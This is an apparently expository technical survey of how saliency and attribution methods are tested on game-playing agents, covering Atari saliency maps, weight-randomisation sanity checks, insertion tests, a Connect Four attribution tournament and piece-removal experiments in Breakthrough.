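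The paper describes the object-saliency correlations as significant for only one of the four changes, but its table gives p-values far below 0.05 for three. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the correlations are weak whether or not they are statistically significant.

The agent played worse when the score was wrong, so it seems to depend on the score, as the maps indicated. But the maps don't show how the agent depends on it. They could highlight the score both for an agent that uses it to keep its place on a route and for one that merely gets confused by unexpected digits.

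The remaining experiment tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent has learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the agent over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and remeasured their saliency. If enemies do become more salient as they approach, the correlations in the table should be negative.

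| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which over 1,000 frames would have the p-value of 0.35 that the paper reports. If so, object saliency has a clear negative correlation in ordinary play for only one of the five enemies.

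Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blur maps either, but in their figures for ordinary play, all five correlations are negative and highly significant. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, four of the five disappeared, as one would expect if something else, such as the part of the maze the agent is in, affects both the distance and the saliency. A weak correlation remained for enemy 1 ($p = 0.01$), which also had the most data, but one result of this size among so many tests could easily be chance.

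### What a changed map refutes

When the highlight fails to follow the tunnel, the map may not reflect what the agent computes, or people may have misread an accurate map and made a wrong claim about the agent. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) raise this problem about the case studies in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

A blur map records exactly how much the network's outputs change when a patch is blurred, so a change in the map means the network's response to blurring has changed. That may not tell us anything about aiming, and the most direct way to check is to watch what the agent does with the moved tunnel.

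| | Highlight follows the tunnel | Highlight doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent aims at the moved tunnel | The claim survives, and the map supports it | The claim survives, but the map missed the tunnel |
| Agent doesn't aim at it | The claim fails, and the highlight was misleading | The claim fails, and the map may be accurate |

Atrey and colleagues observed the right-hand column but not the row. Their result therefore undermines the map as evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that the agent can't aim at tunnels.

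A highlight can also change for reasons that don't refute the claim. A tunnel close to the ball's path offers points sooner than one on the far side of the screen, so a good value estimate should respond to them differently. This explains the change when only the wall was moved, but not when everything was mirrored, because the mirrored game is equivalent for any player. The difference in the mirrored version must come from the network, whose training may rarely have included tunnels on that side. The agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually makes them, in which case a narrower form of the claim would be true.

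The Amidar score experiment did measure behaviour, and it found the opposite mismatch, in which the agent's play changed without a matching change in the saliency map. This is evidence against using the strength of a highlight to predict how the agent will behave, whatever the agent uses the score for.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool to generate hypotheses, which then need to be tested separately. The Ms. Pac-Man agents that ignored the ghosts are a good example of this use.

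### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map can be tested separately from the claim it is used to support, by checking whether it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace the output layer's weights with random ones, make a new map for the same input, and compare it with the original. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. A method whose maps stay the same can't be explaining anything the network learned.

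Tests on image classifiers checked whether saliency maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked much like the originals after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, with the outline of a bird still recognisable. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the attributions also stayed high. But the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer.

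The outline persists because the formula gives every black pixel an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, whether or not the network is trained. Many Atari games draw a few bright objects on a black background, so an integrated-gradients map will highlight objects such as the ball, paddle and bricks even if the network is random. Highlighting the right objects is therefore not evidence that the agent uses them. Most of the information is in the signs and relative sizes of the attributions.

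The test can also reject an accurate method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. An accurate method would then produce similar maps for both networks.

To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for the trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. They conclude that the test's result depends on the task, and that a well-designed version of the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.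 A frame of Pong contains little besides the two paddles and the ball, so it is closer to the digit than to the paired photographs.

### Five perturbation methods on four games

In a study first released in 2021, Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation test to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game to compare five methods.

| Method | How it alters the frame | What it measures |
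|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a square with a single colour | Fall in the chosen action's estimated return |
| Noise Sensitivity (the method of Greydanus and colleagues) | Blurs a circle | Change in the estimates for all actions |
| RISE | Applies thousands of random masks | Average estimate when the pixel is visible |
| LIME | Blacks out random sets of segments | Weight of each segment in a simple model fitted to the estimates |
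| SARFA | Blurs or blacks out a circle | Fall in the chosen action's probability, counted less if the balance among the other actions also shifts |

Most of the maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised the network. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended little on the output layer, which determines the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found the reason by altering one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the chosen action's estimate, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, largely fixed the problem. The weakness therefore comes from adding up the changes for all the actions, as in the example with the logits for left and right.

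LIME did well on two of the three similarity measures and badly on the third, which compares edges. This is probably because LIME divides a frame into the same segments whichever network it explains, so the segment edges always match.

A saliency map that depends on the network's weights can still highlight the wrong pixels. Input-degradation tests check for this by removing or restoring pixels in the order the map ranks them. The deletion version removes the most relevant pixels first, and the network's output should drop quickly if the map is right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) uses deletion to compare gradient and perturbation methods on a Breakout agent.

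Huber and colleagues chose the insertion version because deletion closely resembles how perturbation maps are made. They start from a fully black frame or one of pure random noise and restore 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the most relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are restored, and a good map should make the output rise early.

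They measured two outputs, because a DQN agent's estimate for an action combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The first was the estimate $q(I,a)$ divided by its value for the complete frame. The second was the advantage, the estimate for the chosen action minus the average over all actions:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

Subtracting the average removes the return the agent expects regardless of its action, which can otherwise take up most of a DQN heatmap. The table shows the average scores when the frame starts black. The LIME column uses SLIC, one of the three ways of dividing the frame that the researchers tried, and the last column gives the scores for maps made of random numbers.

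| Game and output | Occlusion | Noise | RISE | LIME | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, estimate | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, estimate | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, estimate | 5.65 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
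| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, estimate | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME did best. For the estimate, Occlusion Sensitivity did best in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME did best in the other two games. Noise Sensitivity was often only slightly better than a random map. These results are averages over very different states (the standard deviation for Occlusion Sensitivity in the first row is 3.2), so the ranking may not hold for a particular frame.

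In Ms. Pac-Man, all the methods except SARFA frequently highlighted the in-game score, while none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. The score is a good guide to how much the agent can still expect to earn, but a player doesn't need it to decide where to go. Both kinds of map could therefore be accurate, each about a different output.

The ranking changes when the test starts from random noise. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps then beat all five methods for the advantage. Much of this depends on the colour a method uses to hide pixels. For the estimate in Ms. Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares scored 3.08 from a black frame and 0.54 from a noisy one, while grey squares scored 0.32 and 2.98. A method does well when it hides pixels in much the same way as the test does, so a high score doesn't establish that a map is faithful in general. Huber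 and colleagues conclude that researchers can use each method to answer a narrower question, such as which objects' presence matters for the choice of action, and should choose the question before the method.

The scores above 1 suggest another problem. The curve for the estimate always ends at 1, so an area much larger than 1 should mean that the network rated partly restored frames far higher than the complete one. These frames can't occur in play, and a map may score well because the order in which its pixels are restored happens to inflate the estimates.

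Neither Huber and colleagues nor Helmboldt includes integrated gradients in their comparisons. The results on the choice of output probably apply to it too, because integrated gradients also requires choosing an output to explain. The results on colour may also apply, since a black or grey baseline has a similar role to a black or grey square.

### A console with known wiring

All of these tests are indirect, because nobody knows which pixels a trained network uses. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) propose testing attribution methods on a system that is fully known, the Atari console itself. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a MOS 6502, the chip on which the Atari's processor is based. The methods produced results that looked meaningful but didn't recover how the chip is organised. The experiment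 didn't include gradient methods, because a chip that works with discrete bits has no useful gradients.

Maier and colleagues built two software versions of the console that have gradients, and released them in June 2026. Both versions match the reference emulator on 64 games, in every byte of memory and every pixel of the screen.

They get gradients by pairing each yes-or-no step with a smooth substitute. A conditional jump in the program, for example, becomes a sigmoid that changes gradually from "don't jump" to "jump". The two are combined as

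$$\text{soft} + \mathrm{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value as it is but blocks its gradient. The value of the whole expression is just the hard one, so the game runs exactly as on the original machine. Its gradient is that of the soft one. The results are therefore surrogate gradients: they belong to the smooth substitute, since the real machine's own slopes are zero or undefined.

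The ground truth is the console's complete mechanism, from the joystick and program through memory to the screen. If an attribution method attributes a pixel to a byte of memory, a researcher can look up whether that byte affects the pixel.

Maier and colleagues use Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon, to show that a gradient can be zero even when an input has an effect. The cannon's position is a whole number, so an ordinary gradient from the screen to the joystick is exactly zero. They added a component that lets the position vary smoothly between columns, and all of the gradient for pushing right then fell on the cannon. In the other direction, from joystick inputs to the cannon moving right, the gradient was +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and 0 for up and down, which matches the wiring.

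Integrated gradients would encounter the same zero slopes, but its completeness check would reveal the problem, because the attributions would sum to zero even though the screen had changed. The successful result also depended on the researchers knowing where to put the smooth component. It confirms that the gradients behave as designed, but doesn't yet show that an attribution method could discover the mechanism by itself.

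The console also leaves an agent's network unexplained. It explains only how the game's state produces the pixels. Connecting a network to the console might eventually let researchers attribute the network's output to an enemy's position in memory instead of a patch of pixels, which would suit the claims that Atrey and colleagues want to test. Maier and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of feasibility and leave ranking attribution methods and studying a trained agent for later work.

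## Connect Four: attribution methods choose what the player sees

The insertion tests on Atari agents scored saliency maps by how a network responded to partly blacked-out frames, but the network had not been trained on such frames. Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network to play Connect Four with some of the pieces' colours hidden. They then had attribution methods compete by selecting which colours to show the network.

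In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into seven columns, each six squares high. The first to get four in a line wins.

### Characteristic functions and Shapley values

In cooperative game theory, a characteristic function $\nu$ gives the payoff $\nu(S)$ that each group $S$ of people could earn by itself. In attribution, the members of the group are input features, and $\nu(S)$ is the network's output when it receives only the features in $S$.

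The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, over all orders of revealing the $d$ features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big(\nu(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-\nu(P_i^{\pi})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

As an invented example, suppose a network finds the winning move only if its input includes the colour of piece A and of at least one of pieces B and C. Its output is 1 if it finds the move and 0 otherwise.

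| Order of revealing | Piece that raises the output from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Adding A raises the output from 0 to 1 in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each, and the three values add up to the output of 1.

The same value can be written as a sum over groups instead of orders:

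$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big)$$

where $[d]$ is the set of all features. The two forms agree because exactly $|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!$ of the $d!$ orders place the group $S$, and nothing else, before $i$. Dividing that number by $d!$ gives the weight in the second formula. For piece A, the groups {B} and {C} each add 1/2, the group {B, C} adds 1 and the empty group adds 0. The sum is 2, and a third of it is 2/3, as before.

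Wäldchen and colleagues omit the factor $1/d$ from the second formula. The three pieces would then get 2, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to three times the output. Their formula over orders, which they use for the calculations, is correct.

An ordinary network isn't a characteristic function, because it needs a value for every input. One solution is to average its output over plausible values of the missing features, but that requires a good model of how those features depend on the known ones. Most attribution methods fill in a baseline instead, which often produces an unrealistic input.

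### Training with hidden colours

The Connect Four network takes three 6 by 7 planes as input, one each for the red pieces, the blue pieces and the open squares. To hide a piece's colour, Wäldchen and colleagues set its entry in the red or blue plane to zero. The square then has a zero in all three planes, which means it holds a piece of unknown colour.

Hiding only the colour lets the network see which columns are full, so it can still make legal moves. This wouldn't work in chess, where the legal moves depend on the type and colour of the pieces.

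The researchers trained three agents by self-play with PPO, the actor-critic algorithm also used for some of the Pong agents. None of them uses tree search. The full-information agent always saw every colour. For the PI-50 agent, the program drew a random share between 0 and 50% at every turn and hid the colours of that share of the pieces, chosen at random. For PI-100, the share could be up to 100%.

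The table compares these agents with an earlier one by Crespo, whose design they extend. The first three rows give win rates over 1,000 games against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The last row shows how often each agent's preferred move matched a perfect solver's move in one 41-move game.

| Test | Crespo's agent | Full information | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with 500 simulations | 92.0% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 68.4% |
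| Search with 1,000 simulations | 89.6% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 46.9% |
| Search with 2,000 simulations | 82.5% | 91.0% | 49.7% | 32.8% |
| Optimal moves, out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

Training on incomplete boards clearly reduced playing strength, although PI-50 is still a capable player that the researchers couldn't beat. The technique also can't explain an existing network, because it requires training a new and probably weaker one. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend the technique mainly for evaluating attribution methods.

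A contest over which colours to reveal makes sense only if seeing more colours helps the player. To check this, the researchers hid different shares of the colours at random and measured how well each agent played. The full-information agent and PI-50 got steadily worse as more colours were hidden. PI-100 was less consistent, and lasted slightly longer against a perfect solver when it saw fewer colours. The researchers chose PI-50 for the contest and always revealed half of the colours, which kept the hidden share within the range PI-50 was trained on.

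### Eight ways to rank the pieces

The researchers compared eight methods of ranking the pieces on the board. Each method explains the policy output for the move to which the network gives the highest probability when its input is the complete board.

| Method | How it scores a piece |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output with respect to the piece's colour entries |
| SmoothGrad | The same slope, averaged over copies of the board with random noise added |
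| Guided backpropagation | The slope, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers |
| Relevance propagation | Share of the output, divided layer by layer in proportion to each unit's contribution |
| Deep Taylor | A form of relevance propagation that bases the shares on a linear approximation of each unit |
| DeepShap | Share of the difference from a baseline, passed back layer by layer to approximate Shapley values |
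| Frank–Wolfe | Weight of the piece in a small set of colours that preserves the move's probability |
| Shapley sampling | Average effect of revealing the piece's colour, over randomly chosen orders |

The last two methods use the network as a characteristic function. If $a^*$ is the most probable move on the complete board $s$, and $s^{(S)}$ is the same board with only the colours in $S$ visible, then

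$$\nu(S) = P(a^*; s^{(S)}).$$

The Frank–Wolfe method is named after the optimisation algorithm it uses. It gives each piece a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the piece's colour entry by that weight, and searches for weights that minimise

$$\big(P(a^*; s) - P(a^*; s[m])\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le k$$

where $s[m]$ is the weighted board and $k$ limits the size of the set. A weight of 0.5 gives a half-revealed colour, so the search passes through unrealistic inputs even though the network knows how to handle hidden colours.

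For the Shapley values, the researchers took about 26,500 samples, aiming for an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their calculation assumes that contributions span a range of 1, but contributions can range from −1 to 1, because revealing a colour can lower the move's probability as well as raise it. The sample size therefore only guarantees an error below 0.02 at that probability.

PI-50's training included no boards with more than half of the colours hidden. To avoid such boards, the researchers also calculated partial Shapley values, which count a piece's contribution only in orders where at least half of the pieces come before it. These values no longer have to add up to the output. In the example with A, B and C, a piece would count only when it comes last. A would get 1/3, since it comes last in two of the six orders and makes the difference in both. B and C would get nothing,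 because when either comes last, the other has already made it unnecessary.

### Finding the winning line

In some Connect Four positions, the important pieces seem obvious. If a move completes a line of four, it wins because of the three pieces already in that line. Wäldchen and colleagues had the agent play against itself and collected 500 end-of-game positions in which it was at least 90% sure of the winning move. They then counted how many of each method's three top-ranked pieces belonged to a line that the move completed.

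Partial Shapley values found at least two of the pieces in at least 75% of the positions, which is far better than chance. If three of 20 pieces on the board form the line, three pieces picked at random would include at least two of them less than 5% of the time.

The Frank–Wolfe method generally did worse. With a small $k$, it tended to find either all three pieces or none, and it often chose pieces that suggested the right move for another reason. With a large $k$, many pieces got the maximum weight of 1, so the researchers had to break ties at random.

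DeepShap, guided backpropagation, the plain gradient and relevance propagation did much better than sampled Shapley values. This is surprising because Shapley values have the strongest theoretical justification of the methods compared, and the network was trained to make them meaningful.

The test assumes that the network chooses the move because of the three pieces in the line. This is plausible, since the policy finds a winning move 99% of the time, but the rules only establish why the move wins. The same move might also block one of the opponent's lines, and the network might respond mainly to that threat.

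An intervention could check this for each position by swapping the colour of one piece in the line with the colour of an opposing piece elsewhere on the board. This breaks the line but keeps the number of pieces of each colour the same. If the move's probability hardly changes, the "ground truth" for that position is wrong. Hiding the colour of one piece in the line wouldn't be enough, because the players take turns, so a network that counts pieces could work out the missing colour.

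*Check Mate* (2022) applies the idea to chess, with a public data set of 30 million positions and explanations that it calls "near ground-truth".

### The tournament

In the tournament, each side consists of an attribution method and a copy of PI-50. At every turn, the method receives the whole board and explains the move PI-50 would choose. The program adds up each piece's absolute attributions in the red and blue planes. It then reveals the colours of the half of the pieces with the highest totals and hides the rest. PI-50 samples its move from the probabilities it assigns to the moves on this incomplete board.

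In one illustrated position, PI-50 blocked a winning threat in the second column when given the complete board. When relevance propagation or a random ranking chose the visible colours, it no longer blocked the threat, which left the opponent free to win.

Every pairing played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The tournament included two controls, one that ranked the pieces at random and one that revealed every colour, but left out sampled Shapley values. The table shows some of Wäldchen and colleagues' results. Each entry is the win rate of the method in that row against the opponent in that column.

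| Method | Complete board | DeepShap | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 26.3% | – | 57.3% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 25.4% | 50.2% | 57.9% | 76.5% | 86.1% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 84.8% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 42.7% | – | 68.6% | 81.9% |
| Deep Taylor | 22.6% | 43.3% | 49.7% | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| Relevance propagation | 16.7% | 39.2% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 81.0% |
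| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.9% | 31.4% | – | 67.6% |
| Random ranking | 6.5% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 32.4% | – |

DeepShap, guided backpropagation and Frank–Wolfe nearly tied for first. The gradient, Deep Taylor and relevance propagation formed a second group, and SmoothGrad came last, although it beat the random ranking about two thirds of the time. The standard deviations are roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, so the order within each group means little. Illegal moves, whose rate reached 6% in some pairings, may also have affected close results.

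Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did badly because its noisy copies aren't valid boards. Adding noise to entries of 1 and 0 might put 0.9 of a red piece and 0.1 of a blue one on the same square. Averaging over noisy copies can smooth out the gradient of an image classifier, because a slightly noisy photograph is still a valid input. In Connect Four, SmoothGrad averages gradients at impossible positions instead of using the gradient at the real one.

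Guided backpropagation succeeded in the tournament despite failing the randomisation test on image classifiers. That failure still calls for caution, because a ranking could do well by favouring pieces in busy areas of the board, whatever the network had learned. Entering guided backpropagation attributions from an untrained network in the tournament would show how much of the method's success depends on what PI-50 learned.

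### Why Shapley sampling did worse

Wäldchen and colleagues traced the weak results of Shapley sampling to the network's behaviour when it sees few colours. When they hid more than half of the colours, PI-100's policy was essentially random in many positions. There is often no clear best move with so few visible colours, so an ideal agent would give every move a similar probability. Training included an entropy term that rewards spreading the probability out, but its weight of 0.01, against 1 for the policy term, was apparently too small.

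This greatly distorts the Shapley values because they give every group size the same total weight. About half of each piece's value therefore comes from boards with fewer than half of the colours visible. If the probability of $a^*$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 on such a board for no good reason, the piece just revealed gets credit for the jump. The results fit this explanation, since partial Shapley values found more of the winning pieces than full ones did for both PI-50 and PI-100.

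The diagnosis doesn't fully explain why the heuristic methods did better than partial Shapley values, which use only boards with at least half of the colours visible. Sampling error is probably too small to explain the gap. Redundancy may partly explain it, because a piece gets little credit if the other visible colours already suggest the move, as happened to B and C in the example. The Shapley values might also be right about the network in some positions where the supposed ground truth is wrong.

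The researchers propose training the network with Q-learning, the method behind DQN agents, because an estimate of the return has a sensible target, such as a 50% chance of winning, even when the agent knows almost nothing. More generally, showing a network incomplete inputs during training is enough only if the training objective also determines what the network should output for them.

### Where integrated gradients would rank

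The tournament and the ground-truth test didn't include integrated gradients. The most similar method they included was DeepShap, which builds on DeepLIFT. Both methods are complete, and they give identical attributions for a network that only adds up separate effects.

They can disagree once a network has several layers. Take the three-in-a-row detector, $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, and build it in two steps:

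$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = \max(0,\; x_3 + h - 1)$$

For entries between 0 and 1, this version gives the same output as the original detector. Integrated gradients therefore assigns each piece 1/3 in both versions, with an empty row as the baseline. The usual DeepLIFT rule, which DeepShap uses, treats each unit separately and divides its total change in proportion to the changes in its inputs. The final unit's output rises by 1, and $x_3$ and $h$ contribute equally, so each gets 1/2. The rule then splits $h$'s share equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, giving them 1/4 each. DeepShap would rank the third piece first only because of how the network is wired.

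DeepShap's results therefore show that a method based on differences from a baseline can do well in this setting, but they don't show where integrated gradients would rank. SmoothGrad's result suggests that integrated gradients might do poorly, since both methods evaluate slopes at fractional colours and SmoothGrad came last. But the Frank–Wolfe method also works with fractional colours, and it tied for first.

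Training with hidden colours would at least provide a good baseline for integrated gradients, namely the same position with every colour hidden. This baseline keeps the occupied squares occupied, and PI-100 was trained on boards like it. PI-50 wasn't, so for PI-50 it would be better to average over baselines with half of the colours hidden at random.

### Useful information and information used

Methods do well in the tournament by revealing useful colours. The tournament tests faithfulness only if the network relied on those same colours when it chose its move.

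The Frank–Wolfe results are evidence against that assumption. The method tied for first place in the tournament, but it was worse than Shapley sampling at finding the winning line, and the researchers saw it pick pieces that supported the right move for a different reason. The reason makes no difference in the tournament as long as PI-50 makes a good move.

Useful information would also differ from the information the network relies on if the network had learned a shortcut. Suppose PI-50 moves to the centre whenever a certain harmless piece is blue, and in some position this is a mistake. A faithful method would reveal that piece, so PI-50 would probably repeat the mistake and lose. A method that revealed the opponent's threat might lead PI-50 to a better move and a win. The faithful method would then score lower in the tournament, even though a researcher checking for unintended features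 would want the method that exposed the shortcut.

One way to fix this problem is to measure how often PI-50 makes the same move as it would with the complete board. A method would then also get credit for revealing the reasons behind bad moves. Like Fidelity in the Honor of Kings study, this measure would still test only whether the visible colours are sufficient for the move, not whether the network used them.

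Another weakness is that the tournament boards are less familiar to PI-50 than they seem. It trained with colours hidden at random, whereas an attribution method hides them systematically. Suppose a board has ten red and ten yellow pieces, and a method reveals only the red ones. Hiding the colours of ten pieces at random would produce this board with a probability of 1 in 184,756, because there are that many ways to choose ten pieces from 20. PI-50 may respond oddly to such one-sided boards, which could account for some of a method's wins or losses. Still, these boards differ much less from the training data than a half-black Atari frame does, and the researchers could reduce the difference by continuing PI-50's training on boards masked by the attribution methods.

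## Breakthrough: do the highlighted pieces decide the game?

The Connect Four tournament tested whether attribution methods pick out pieces that help a player find a good move. For Breakthrough, Pálsson and Björnsson instead let the game continue and checked whether the highlighted pieces decided it (*Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents*, 2022). They compared seven attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The paper is also part of Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), which gives fuller results.

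### The game and the network

In Breakthrough, a player wins by being the first to get a piece to the far end of the board or by capturing every opposing piece, and draws are impossible. This version uses a board with five columns and six rows, and each player starts with ten pieces on the two rows nearest them. A piece moves one square forward, either straight or diagonally, but can capture only diagonally.

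The researchers trained an AlphaZero-like network on 630,000 games of self-play, with 200 search simulations per move. They have no objective measure of its strength, but report that it beats every human it plays, including an expert-level chess player. The input has three planes: the pieces of the player to move, the opponent's pieces, and a plane that is all ones if White is to move and all zeros if Black is. Unlike AlphaZero, the network receives only the current position, so there are no history planes in which a deleted piece would still appear. The attributions explain the value output, which runs from −1 to 1.

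| Method | How it scores a piece |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in the value when the piece is removed |
| Gradient times input | Slope of the value at the actual position |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the path from the baseline |
| GradientShap | Slopes at random points between the baseline and noisy copies of the position |
| DeepLIFT | Share of the difference from the baseline, passed back through the layers |
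| LIME | Weight of the piece in a simple model fitted to the network's outputs |
| Shapley Value Sampling | Average effect of adding the piece, over randomly chosen orders |

Most of the methods use a baseline of all zeros, which in this encoding is an empty board with Black to move. That position can't occur in play. If White is to move in the actual position, the colour plane also changes along the path and can receive some of the attribution, so the attributions of the pieces alone may not add up to the change in value.

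### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers of text and images. It first describes the input $x$ by yes-or-no features, such as whether each piece is on the board. It then switches off random sets of these features and runs the network on each altered input $z$. Finally, it fits a linear model $g$ by making the following sum small:

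$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's output, $z'$ is the list of features that are on, and $D$ is the distance from the original input, so samples close to the original count most. The weight of each feature in $g$ is its attribution. The original method also limits the number of features with nonzero weights, so that people can read the result.

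In an invented example, a position has two pieces and LIME uses all four combinations of keeping or removing them. It gives the full position a weight of 1, each position with one piece missing 1/2, and the empty board 1/4.

| Output | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: $x_1x_2$ | 1, 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either enough: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
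| Each adds half: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

LIME gives a redundant piece some credit, while occlusion gives it none. LIME also partly distinguishes the three cases, which Shapley values don't do. The more sharply the weights fall with distance, the closer LIME's results get to occlusion's.

A linear model may fit the network badly even near the original input, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the samples can be used to estimate the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that random sampling also adds uncertainty, so two runs may rank similar pieces differently. For Breakthrough, Pálsson and Björnsson restricted LIME's samples to zeros and ones, so no sample contains a fraction of a piece.

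### Removing one piece

The researchers first inspected the maps by eye. In one position, occlusion highlighted an advanced white piece and the piece supporting it. They say an expert would agree, because the two can win the game together. LIME and Shapley Value Sampling gave nearly identical maps, and the integrated gradients map also looked plausible, so only the gradient times input map was indecisive.

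To compare the methods more rigorously, Pálsson and Björnsson took 10,000 positions from self-play, each 10 to 30 moves into a game. For each method, they removed the piece it ranked highest among those of the player to move, then let the agent play both sides to the end. Pálsson's thesis also reports the results of removing each method's lowest-ranked piece.

The results fall into nine groups based on the network's value before the removal. The table shows the share of games that the player to move won, as a simple average over the nine groups and for the group of even positions, whose average value is 0.

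| Method | Highest removed, all groups | Highest removed, even positions | Lowest removed, all groups | Lowest removed, even positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 32% | 31% | 47% | 46% |
| LIME | 33% | 34% | 53% | 55% |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 33% | 38% | 54% | 58% |
| DeepLIFT | 33% | 35% | 47% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | 34% | 38% | 46% | 43% |
| GradientShap | 34% | 36% | 53% | 54% |
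| Gradient times input | 44% | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| No piece removed | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Six of the seven methods were about equally good at finding an important piece. In the most favourable positions, removing that piece cut the share of wins from 90% to between 50% and 57%. Gradient times input did much worse. In even positions, removing the piece it ranked highest had about the same effect as removing the one it ranked lowest.

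The methods differ more at the bottom of the ranking. Removing the piece that Shapley Value Sampling ranked lowest helped the player, raising the share of wins in even positions from 51% to 58%. Pálsson suggests that losing an unimportant piece might help a player avoid zugzwang, where every available move worsens the player's position. But a player with fewer pieces usually has fewer spare moves, so the piece may instead have been blocking others. Removing the piece that integrated gradients ranked lowest reduced the share of wins to 43%, the worst result of all.

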